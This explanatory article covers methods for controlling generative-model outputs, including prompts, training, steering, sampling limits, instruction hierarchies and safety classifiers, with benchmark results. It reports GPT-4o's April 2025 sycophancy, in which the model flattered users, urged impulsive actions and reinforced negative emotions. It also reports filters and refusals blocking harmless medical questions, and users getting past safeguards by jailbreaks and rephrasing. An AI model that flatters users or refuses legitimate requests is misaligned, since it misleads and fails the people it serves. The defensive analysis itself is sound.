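# Fine-grained control of what deployed generative models produce

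## What it means to control a model's outputs, and why precision matters

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other media using patterns learned from a very large collection of examples. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT runs on such models, and Midjourney is a well-known one for images. Output control is any deliberate means of making a model's outputs have or lack a stated property, such as a particular language, length or tone, or a dangerous detail. The crudest kind is coarse filtering, which either allows or blocks a whole request or answer. Fine-grained control changes one property of an output by a chosen amount while leaving the rest unchanged, which is the hard part.

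### How a model produces text or an image

Nearly all current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as the process that adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. After training, the weights normally don't change, and every user of that version uses the same weights.

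A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a word or part of a word. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, which usually means the user's question plus instructions that a developer has placed in front of it. The network turns the prompt into numbers and passes them from layer to layer. The intermediate numbers are the activations, and unlike the weights they arise afresh for each prompt. At the end the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

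$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low value concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high value spreads it out. Sampling means picking the next token according to these probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, runs the network again, and repeats this until the model produces an end token. Because the pick is usually random, the same prompt can lead to different answers.

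Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, the software adds noise to pictures until no structure remains, and the network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and the network removes a little at a time, with the text prompt guiding each step. The randomness comes from the starting noise and, in standard versions, from fresh noise added at every step, rather than from picking a next word.

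### Five places to intervene

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts an assistant on its website. The assistant must answer in plain Spanish, in under 100 words, and must never state how much of a medicine would kill a person. It should still help with all related questions, including what the normal dose is and what to do after accidentally taking a double dose.

The easiest place to start is the prompt. The chain puts its three rules before the customer's question and can revise them the same day. The answers will mostly be in Spanish. But the rules are only more input text, so they shift the probabilities of different outputs without ruling any out. The model can still produce an answer of 112 words, and a persistent customer may get the forbidden number after a few attempts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a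 request or splitting it into smaller steps.

The chain could also change the weights by training the model further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the developer rates the model's own answers with one or more reward signals and updates the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. For the pharmacy, this would mean rewarding short, plain Spanish answers that leave out the lethal quantity, until the model gives them without being reminded. However, the model uses the same weights for all its other tasks, and *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) names damage to a model's other abilities as a known side effect of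 such retraining. The chain would also have to train the model again if it later preferred a length of 150 words.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Engineers might record activations on plain and on technical Spanish, compute the difference, and use it to shift the model's activations towards plain Spanish. This suits a diffuse quality like plainness, but it is much less obvious what to shift to get "under 100 words". Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which a business renting a model over the internet often lacks.

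When sampling, software can set the probability of certain tokens to zero before picking the next one, or stop after a fixed number of tokens. A hard stop guarantees a maximum length but may cut the answer off mid-sentence. A ban on digits would keep out the lethal quantity in figures, but it would also block "1 tablet every 8 hours" and the poison line's telephone number, and the model could still spell the quantity out in words.

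Finally, the system can check the finished output before the customer sees it. A line of code can count words, but recognising a lethal quantity takes judgement, so operators use a classifier, a smaller system that scores a request or answer for harm and acts when the score passes a threshold. A low threshold will block harmless answers about the maximum daily dose, while a high one will let some lethal quantities through. What the classifier does next matters as much as the threshold. If it can only block, a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets gets no answer, whereas deleting one sentence or having the model write a second draft can keep the useful part.

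So each requirement suits a different method. A count at the end works for length, a prompt or some training works for language, and the lethal quantity probably needs several overlapping measures. Such overlap is standard advice, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends it as "defence-in-depth".

### The grain of a control

How fine a control is depends on what it acts on, how much it can vary, and whom it affects. A control can be fine in one of these respects and coarse in another. For example, a classifier computes a continuous score, but if it uses the score only to block or allow, the customer gets an on/off switch for the whole exchange.

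ChatGPT offers an everyday example of finer control. In December 2025, OpenAI gave users settings for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, each with "more", "less" and "default" options, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes the "less warm" setting as a more neutral tone at the same length and completeness. This is fine-grained control almost by definition, because one property changes in steps, for one user, while the substance stays the same. The page gives sample answers to show the intended effect but no measurements. Research methods can offer a continuous dial instead of three steps. Rodríguez and colleagues built one that runs from 0 to 1 and works on both text and image models.

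The question of whom a control affects gets less attention, but it may be the most important one for the pharmacy. A hospital pharmacist has good reason to ask for the toxic dose that the public assistant withholds. A rule in the weights applies to everyone who uses that version of the model, while a rule in the prompt can differ from one login to the next. OpenAI handles this with a chain of command. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company's instructions take priority over those of the developer who builds on the model, and the developer's take priority over the user's.

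### What precision buys

The most obvious benefit of precise control is that users get what they ask for. OpenAI acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default can capture every preference among the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. But a setting helps only if it works, and when Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested controllability in *GenCtrl*, they found it "surprisingly fragile".

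Precise control also limits misuse with less disruption to legitimate users. The same knowledge often helps both careful and malicious users. A model that writes working software can help write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers may help someone plan an attack. Blocking the whole subject stops both kinds of user, while removing only the dangerous detail lets most of the legitimate work continue. Safe-completion applies this idea by having the model help as far as the safety policy allows, instead of either complying in full or refusing.

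Precise promises also give people better grounds for trust. If an operator promises "under 100 words, in Spanish, no lethal quantities", an outsider can test that on a thousand questions, whereas "the assistant behaves responsibly" is much harder to test. However, writing a behaviour down does not ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how its models should behave, that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it. Pre-release testing is also limited by what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

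Many jobs need an output that satisfies a condition every time, but a language model produces a plausible continuation of its prompt. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Assured Autonomy*, though they grant that a plausible answer is usually good enough for a first draft or a brainstorm. They work in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run things like supply chains and hospitals. They separate semantic constraints, which concern attributes and preferences, from structural ones, such as capacity limits, which decide whether an action is possible at all. In the pharmacy, plain Spanish is a semantic constraint. If the assistant could also reserve medicines, "never reserve more boxes than the shop has" would be a structural one. A stiff sentence makes an answer slightly worse, but the shop cannot fill a reservation for boxes it does not have.

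Average compliance is a misleading measure here. Suppose every answer tests the rule about lethal quantities, and the rule holds in 99.9% of them. At 10,000 answers a day, the assistant still breaks the rule ten times a day, and those ten cases may account for nearly all the harm it does. Dai and colleagues conclude that "prompts are not enforceable constraints" and that adding an external checker changes the model's role, so that the model proposes an output and a separate system decides whether to accept it. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it cannot establish how often models fail in practice. On failure rates, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that current techniques reduce them, though not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

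### An imprecise change: GPT‑4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI first explained that it had wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive and effective across many tasks. The update made the model markedly sycophantic, meaning that its responses pleased the user at the expense of honesty. OpenAI reported in a fuller account on 2 May that, besides the visible flattery, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, none of which the company had intended.

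OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. The feedback change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Adding a signal can do harm by weakening the influence of an existing one. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum, $R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, where $r_1$ is the established signal and $r_2$ the new one. If $r_2$ favours different answers, $r_1$ has less influence on the model, even if $r_1$ itself is unchanged. Users' clicks sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

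OpenAI's standard evaluations before launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' reaction. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of every conversation) to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the old model weights, a complete fix that took about 24 hours.

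This intervention was coarse in every respect, because it changed several behaviours at once, gave users no way to adjust them, and altered the default for everyone. It is less clear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback contributed. OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes and called this explanation an early assessment.

A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence that changing a model's tone can also change the substance of its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, including an earlier GPT‑4o, on real conversations whose answers they had rewritten to sound warmer while aiming to keep the content. The probability of a wrong answer rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. When users stated a false belief,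 the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on cold, terse rewrites of the same conversations, and these did about as well as the originals or better. Warmth training barely changed scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except in the smallest model, whose knowledge score fell. The models date from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones, but errors rose in all five.

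OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a later case in which training meant for users of one optional personality appears to have affected other users too. It traces the frequent goblins and gremlins in its models' metaphors to the training of the "Nerdy" personality. One reward signal, which OpenAI applied only under that personality, favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so most of the effect stayed within that personality. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI attributes this to the model carrying the habit over, and to some of its own answers that mentioned goblins going back into later training data. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT‑5.5 had already started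 training. For that model's use in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added a prompt instruction to reduce mentions of goblins.

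## How far instructions can control a model, and how to measure it

The most common way to control a model is to tell it what you want, and researchers also use prompting as the baseline for steering. Anyone who relies on instructions assumes that the model can produce the wanted output, that it can do so whatever came earlier in the conversation, and that the result will match the amount requested. GenCtrl, by Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Apple, makes each assumption measurable. It uses a method from control theory, the mathematics engineers use to work out whether they can drive a machine or process to a chosen state.

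### Dialogue as a control process

Control theory describes a system by its state, the inputs that change the state, and a measured output. In GenCtrl, the state $x_t$ is the text or image that the model produces at turn $t$, and $x_0$ is the prompt that opens the conversation. The input $u_t$ is whatever the user can vary, which in the experiments is the instruction. A fixed function $h$ turns each text or image into the measured output $y_t$. For the pharmacy's length rule, $h$ would count words.

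$$x_{t+1} = \phi(x_t, \ldots, x_0;\ u_t, \ldots, u_0), \qquad y_t = h(x_t)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the model. The method needs no knowledge of how $\phi$ works inside, so it applies to any model that accepts queries.

The reachable set contains every measured value that some sequence of inputs can produce from one particular starting prompt after $t$ turns:

$$\mathcal{R}(x_0, \mathcal{U}, t) = \{\, y : \text{some } u_0, \ldots, u_{t-1} \in \mathcal{U} \text{ gives } y_t = y \,\}$$

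Suppose a conversation opens with "Hi" and the user can request a string of any length from 1 to 10 characters. If the model only returns strings of 2, 3, 5 or 8 characters, those four lengths are the reachable set, and no request will produce a 7-character string.

Strictly defined, the controllable set contains only the values that are reachable from every starting prompt. One unusual prompt among millions could then empty the set, so Cheng and colleagues keep a value if it is reachable from at least a share $1-\alpha$ of starting prompts. In their example, a conversation can open with "Hi", "Hello", "Hey" or nothing, and each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 is reachable from three of the four openings. With $\alpha = 0.25$, all four lengths belong to the controllable set, even if the opening that fails differs between lengths.

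A model that can produce every length from 1 to 10 characters may still be poorly calibrated, returning 8 characters when the user asks for 3. GenCtrl checks calibration with three metrics. Spearman's $\rho$ measures how consistently larger requests bring larger outputs, Pearson's $R$ measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and the mean absolute error is the average gap between requested and actual values.

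### How many samples the method needs

Nobody can try every prompt, so GenCtrl estimates these sets from random samples and calculates how many samples are enough. It first divides the range of possible measurements into $N$ bins, because no finite test could check every value of a continuous score. It ignores any bin that random instructions hit with probability below $p$.

Take a single starting prompt. If a bin comes up with probability at least $p$, then $m$ independent samples all miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. There are at most $N$ such bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Setting this equal to a tolerated error $\delta_R$ and solving for $m$ gives the first bound:

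$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta_R/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

With 10 bins, $p = 0.05$ and $\delta_R = 0.001$, the fraction is $\log(0.0001)/\log(0.95) \approx 179.6$, so each starting prompt needs 180 samples.

The next step is to draw $k$ starting prompts at random, estimate the reachable set of each, and keep only the values that appear in all of them. A value that fewer than $1-\alpha$ of prompts can reach will survive this with probability below $(1-\alpha)^k$. Markov's inequality, a standard result that limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, turns this into a second bound:

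$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits how much the estimate may err by including values that don't belong, and $\delta_C$ is the tolerated chance of exceeding that limit. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta_C = 0.05$, the result is $\log(0.005)/\log(0.9) \approx 50.3$, which rounds up to 51 starting prompts. At 180 samples each, the test takes 9,180 conversations.

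All 51 reachable sets have to be right at once, so the overall confidence is $(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k = 0.95 \times 0.999^{51} \approx 0.90$. With a per-prompt error of 0.05 instead of 0.001, it would fall to $0.95 \times 0.95^{51} \approx 0.07$, and each prompt would still need 104 samples, down from 180.

To check the first bound, Cheng and colleagues used 10,000 responses from one model to approximate the truth and ran the procedure 200 times. The formula gave 104 samples, but about 40 were enough, so the bound is somewhat conservative.

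The step from single prompts to the controllable set is more doubtful. The paper claims that the final estimate never leaves out a value that belongs in the controllable set, but keeping only the values that appear in all 51 reachable sets doesn't guarantee this. When $\alpha = 0.1$, a value that can be reached from 95% of starting prompts belongs in the controllable set. If the other 5% never produce it, the probability that it appears in all 51 is only $0.95^{51}$, or about 7%. Full coverage of the range is therefore strong evidence of control, but a gap may come from only a few starting prompts.

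### What the experiments found

The main text experiment used three small open models with 3 or 4 billion weights each (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B). Each model had to write a story with a stated percentage of formality, and a separate neural network scored the result. If the score missed the target, the next message gave both numbers and asked the model to try again, for up to five turns in total.

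Without examples, none of the three models covered the full range within five turns, and all tended towards formal text. With five scored examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Qwen3-4B was the best calibrated, with a median error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered more of the range in one turn with examples than in five turns of feedback without them, but feedback helped SmolLM3-3B more than examples did.

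The models often overshot their targets instead of moving steadily closer, even though each feedback message contained both the target and the score. In one sample dialogue, Qwen3-4B had a target of 25.65% and scored 12.27%, then 25.24%. In another, the target was 96.31%. The first attempt scored 99.72%, and the next four were minor variations on one sentence, all scoring about 99.6%. Qwen3-4B usually picked the example nearest to the target and changed a word or two, which suggests that it used the examples as templates and had learned little about the scale.

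Across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, prompted without examples, coverage of the formality range kept rising with size, but calibration improved mostly among the smallest models and then levelled off. The 14B model did respond to the requests, as the correlations show, but it still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Outputs picked at random would miss by 0.33, and a program that always wrote text of formality 0.5 would also miss by 0.25.

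Success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. When given examples, Qwen3-4B always produced odd and even numbers on request, but Gemma3-4B did not. When asked to write a sentence with a given average word length, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range, while Qwen3-4B covered only 7% and often produced stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.

For images, the researchers requested between 0 and 20 objects of a given kind on a white background and counted them with an automatic detector. The best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects. The number it drew rose with the number requested, with correlations above 0.9, but a user who wanted 8 could easily get 5 or 11. Some of that error may come from the detector. Location was even harder to control, because the models tended to put the object in the centre. FLUX-s could place it in all five positions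 tested, but often not in the one requested.

Colour saturation shows why coverage and calibration need separate measures. FLUX-s and another image model, SDXL, produced images across the whole range of saturation, but the correlation between the requested and actual values stayed below 0.1, so a user who asks for "30% saturation" is unlikely to get it. The paper's main text calls saturation "not controllable", but under its own formal definition both models are controllable and poorly calibrated.

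None of these language models has more than 14 billion weights, and the guarantees hold only for the chosen instructions, starting prompts and measure. Another language model wrote the openings in the formality test, so the test gives little evidence about conversations with worried pharmacy customers. The method also needs many more samples when several properties matter together. Three properties with 10 bins each make 1,000 combinations. These can't all have a probability of 5%, so $p$ has to fall to about 0.001, and the first bound rises from 180 samples per starting prompt to about 13,800. Cheng and colleagues suggest using coarser bins, perhaps only "safe" and "unsafe".

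### Degrees and side effects in larger models

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, studied a similar problem in larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. They asked the models to rewrite texts to be, for example, "slightly more formal" or "much longer", and measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Each text is then a point in a four-dimensional space, and each request is an arrow from the original text's position $z_0$ to a target $z^*$.

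If the model's rewrite lands at $\hat z$, the error $z^* - \hat z$ has a part that lies along the arrow and a part at right angles to it:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\text{error along the arrow}}{\lVert z^* - z_0\rVert}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\text{error at right angles}}{\lVert \hat z - z_0\rVert}$$

Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.4 harder to read and no more formal, and the rewrite is 0.3 harder and 0.3 more formal. Miscalibration is $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$. The text moved a total distance of $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.42$, so the side-effect score is $0.3/0.42 \approx 0.71$.

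That is roughly how the best model performed, with a median side-effect score of 0.718. Larger models came closer to the requested amount, but their side effects hardly improved. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in an 8-billion-weight Llama to 0.455 in a 70-billion-weight version. When a request mentioned only reading difficulty, the Llama 3.3 model also made the text more formal, presumably because the two go together in ordinary writing. Requests that went against this pattern, such as "harder to read but less formal", had a median total error of 0.535, compared with 0.404 for requests that followed it.

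Rewording the prompt did little to reduce side effects, even when it told the model to change nothing else. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the smallest measured error worked better. With four attempts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1. In GenCtrl's terms, good rewrites are reachable, but the model seldom produces one on the first try when instructed to. Further gains took many more attempts, since doubling the number lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

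### Several precise instructions at once

Real prompts usually contain more than one requirement, and the pharmacy's prompt has three even before it covers its products. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints at a time and checked every answer with a program. A typical task was to write an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e" or any word longer than eight letters, and with certain words included.

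The best model, GPT-5.5, satisfied 79.8% of the individual constraints and met every constraint in 64.2% of the tasks. Its rate of complete success first fell below half at seven constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus reached that point at six, and 12 of the 15 models at three or fewer. These rankings are approximate. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, put its answer between the requested markers only 47% of the time. Otherwise, the program had to score its entire response, including stray reasoning.

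The drop is steep because the failures are nearly independent, so the probabilities of success multiply. If each of seven constraints holds 90% of the time, all seven hold only $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$ of the time. To satisfy all seven in 99% of answers, a model would have to satisfy each one about 99.86% of the time. Each added constraint reduced compliance with structural constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs, twice as much as compliance with vocabulary constraints. A model has to keep track of a count until the last sentence, but it can avoid a forbidden word one choice at a time. The model is therefore likely to break the pharmacy's 100-word limit before it breaks the rule about Spanish.

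Planning the answer in advance made no difference in Vasileva's tests, and self-correction or five attempts allowed only one or two more constraints. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (IBM, 2025) also improved answers after generation, gaining up to 7 percentage points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten. They attribute an important part of the decline to tension between the instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, because Vasileva screened out incompatible combinations and still found a collapse. A developer who keeps adding rules to a prompt will probably run into both problems.

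Other tests give very different figures depending on what they count. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews many of them. In one, the best of 20 models included 68% of the required words when a prompt listed 500. In another, GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of expert-written dialogues. The best model fully followed the long instructions of real agent applications in fewer than 30% of cases. In another test, all five models almost never gave a flawless answer when they had 80 rules to follow. GPT-5's score fell by 18.3% when it had to solve every rewording of a task to get credit for it.

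Measured compliance depends heavily on how answers are checked. In one study that Kutomanov describes, the share of answers found to follow all ten instructions was 65.7% when a language model judged them and 21.3% when a program checked them. His own test needs no judge, because each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text and a program can check every replacement. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle about 37 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. The test measures capacity in fixed units with a margin of error, but so far it covers only that model.

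These findings weaken the GenCtrl result for single, easily checked requirements, which newer and larger models meet far more reliably than a 4-billion-weight model hits a formality score. They weaken it much less for requests to adjust a quality by degree, where Chang and colleagues found better calibration but persistent side effects, and hardly at all for combinations of rules. Chang's models date from 2025 or earlier and Vasileva's list stops at GPT-5.5, so current models may do better on both kinds of request. None of these studies ran GenCtrl's own procedure on a frontier model, so we still don't know how much of the formality range such a model covers from nearly every opening.

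### When the operator and the user disagree

GenCtrl's starting prompts had nothing to do with formality, so nothing in the conversation conflicted with the instruction. That made the task easier in one respect than deployment, where some users want exactly what the operator has ruled out. The usual solution is an instruction hierarchy, a ranking like OpenAI's chain of command. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes the ideal outcome of a conflict: the model rejects the conflicting part of the user's request and still helps with the rest.

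Small open models often fail to follow the system prompt when the user's message conflicts with it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in a structured data format or in plain prose. Each model followed an instruction at least 94% of the time when it was given alone. When the system prompt contained one instruction of a pair and the user's message contained the other, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%.

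To test whether the system prompt gave an instruction more weight, the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message. In three models, an instruction carried more weight in the system prompt, and in two the placement made no real difference. In the other three, two Llama models and a Qwen model, it carried less weight there, so an operator who builds on one of those would do better to put the rule in the user's message with the customer's question.

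Frontier models are much more dependable. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between system prompt and user in *IH-Benchmark*, and the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of cases on average. GPT-5.4 reached 98.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 93.1%. Without a conflict the average was 96.6%, so conflict lowered it by about 12 points. The authors work for HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems and has a commercial interest in the problem, but they describe their scoring in detail.

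The averages combine kinds of rule that models followed at very different rates. Models kept to permitted topics and attitudes 93.8% of the time. When the system prompt required certain details and the user wanted them left out, models followed the system prompt 68.7% of the time. They obeyed a ban on one particular tool (an outside program that a model can call, such as a search or a database) in 89.5% of cases, but a ban on all tools in only 53.2%. For the pharmacy, "talk only about medicines" is therefore a more reliable rule than "always include the warning about alcohol".

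Wording helps with conflicting instructions, unlike with side effects. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, average compliance on a shared set of conflicts rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Another clause prescribing the exact words of the refusal lowered the average to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1's score from 88.6% to 41.1%. Answers then had to include those words as well as follow the rule, so the drop doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often.

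Tests of how models handle conflicting instructions need careful grading. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that when a user's instructions conflict with the system prompt, judge models often prefer the answer that obeys the user and violates the system prompt. Most of the judges did worse than random guessing on such examples. McCauley and colleagues graded responses with programs where they could, and their judge model agreed with human graders on all 300 responses in a validation sample.

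Their pass mark also has a different kind of weakness, because a refusal can count as success when the rule is a prohibition. Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant for both the normal and the lethal dose of a painkiller. An assistant that gives only the normal dose obeys the operator and passes, but so does one that refuses to answer at all. The pharmacy therefore can't tell, even from a score of 98%, how many customers would leave without the dose they need.

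## Filters around the model: how they decide and whom they block

A model may not follow its instructions, so operators often add separate filters to check requests and answers. A filter's quality and the threshold its operator chooses both affect how often it blocks harmless questions. The share of its alarms that are false also depends on how rare real harm is.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. An input classifier first gives the question a score $s$ between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the question is to be harmful. If $s$ exceeds the threshold $\theta$, the customer gets a standard refusal and the question never reaches the model. Otherwise the model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer in the same way.

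Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still producing it, so a classifier that waited for the complete answer would delay the display. A streaming classifier produces a new score after every token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes the threshold at the 60th token, the software stops the answer there. The user has already seen the first 59 tokens, which may include harmful text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Constitutional Classifiers* with 10,000 answers to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. In 117 of them, the score passed the threshold only after harmful text had appeared.

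Moving the threshold changes which mistakes the filter makes. Suppose the harmless answer about the maximum daily dose scores 0.62, and a harmful answer that includes a lethal quantity scores 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both, 0.7 passes both, and 0.6 blocks the harmless answer while passing the harmful one. No threshold gets both right, because the classifier scored the harmless answer higher than the harmful one.

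Over many exchanges, the scores of harmless and harmful text overlap, and each threshold gives two error rates:

$$\text{false positive rate} = P(s > \theta \mid \text{harmless}), \qquad \text{miss rate} = P(s \le \theta \mid \text{harmful})$$

Raising $\theta$ lowers the first rate and raises the second. To lower both, the operator needs a better classifier, or one with more information.

The choice of threshold can greatly change how much a filter blocks. Microsoft's filter, Azure AI Content Safety, grades text as safe, low, medium or high in severity. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) ran it on 1,250 test conversations, about half of which opened with a harmful prompt. When the filter checked only the answers, it blocked 41.0% of them at the "low" threshold, 9.6% at "medium" and 1.8% at "high". Not every customer can choose a threshold, because many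 commercial products return a verdict without any underlying score, according to *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for filters.

Hu's team, from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, also compared filtering requests, answers or both. At the medium threshold, the filter blocked 41 of the 632 harmless prompts when it checked requests, 26 when it checked answers and 65 when it checked both. Checking only answers probably blocked fewer because the models (GPT-4 and GPT-5.1) already handled most harmful requests safely, which left less to filter. But users saw a harmful answer in 2.40% of conversations when the filter checked only answers, compared with 1.28% when it checked requests and 0.96% when it checked both. An answer filter may also act too late if the model can take actions, such as reserving a medicine, before it finishes its reply.

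### Why most flags can be false

Even an accurate filter can flag mostly harmless exchanges if harmful ones are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95 of the 100 and flags 5,000 exchanges in all. Of those 5,000 flags, 4,905 (98%) are false.

Let $h$ be the share of exchanges that are harmful, $r$ the share of harmful exchanges that the filter catches, and $f$ its false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is then

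$$\frac{r\,h}{r\,h + f\,(1-h)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.00001}{0.95 \times 0.00001 + 0.00049 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.019$$

The false positive rate in this example is only about 0.05%, but harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to 1. For half the flags to be correct, the filter would need a false positive rate about 50 times lower while still catching the same 95 cases.

False flags tend to cluster on topics that resemble the forbidden one, so an overall false-flag rate of 0.05% can be negligible for most users but high for a few. If 1% of the traffic is about biology and all the false flags fall there, the filter blocks 4,905 of 100,000 biology exchanges, or nearly 5%, while users who ask about other topics see no false blocks. A biologist who asks 20 questions a day would then have about a 63% chance of at least one block each day, assuming each question carries the same independent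 risk.

These numbers are invented, since nobody outside the companies knows how many exchanges are harmful. As a partial check on real traffic, Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 inputs from a Microsoft product over two days, with filters on both requests and answers. The system blocked 0.149% of all exchanges. Blocked exchanges with a safe prompt made up 0.118% of all exchanges, so about four in five blocks affected people who had asked something safe. An automatic grader decided which prompts were safe, because privacy rules kept staff from reading them, and some of the blocked answers may have been harmful even though the prompts weren't.

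Outside evaluations support the idea that false positives cluster among harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured the gap between the share of harmful requests a filter blocks and the share of harmless requests it blocks. For one text filter, the gap was 87 percentage points with ordinary harmless requests but only 22 with harmless requests chosen to be hard to tell from harmful ones. For a filter that also reads images, the gap fell from more than 80 points to about 20. A second text filter's gap fell only from 80 points to 71, which suggests that such mistakes are partly avoidable.

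A filter with very few false positives may still miss many harmful queries. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a test with high-risk medical questions, OpenAI's moderation service blocked almost no harmless queries but only 46% of the harmful ones. That may still be a reasonable first layer for the pharmacy, which must avoid turning away worried parents. It would be a poor defence against weapons-making, where one harmful answer that gets through could matter far more than many refusals.

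### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built its Constitutional Classifiers for that second kind of problem. They aim to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and above all universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that defeat a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field.

The "constitution" lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining common medications and school chemistry. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each entry, and Sharma and colleagues created more by translating, paraphrasing and otherwise altering them. They then trained an input classifier and a streaming output classifier on these examples. Including examples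 from the permitted list improved robustness by more than 40% at a fixed limit on false positives. A classifier that recognises harmless chemistry better can use a stricter threshold without blocking more of it.

To set the thresholds, the researchers first limited how many false positives they would accept on several sets of conversations. On one set of real multi-turn chats, for example, they allowed refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point. They then chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. A filter's false positive rate therefore depends partly on what its developer decides in advance to accept.

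With these classifiers, the success rate of automated attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%, and the system used 23.7% more computing power. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Because that increase amounts to only 19 conversations, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points.

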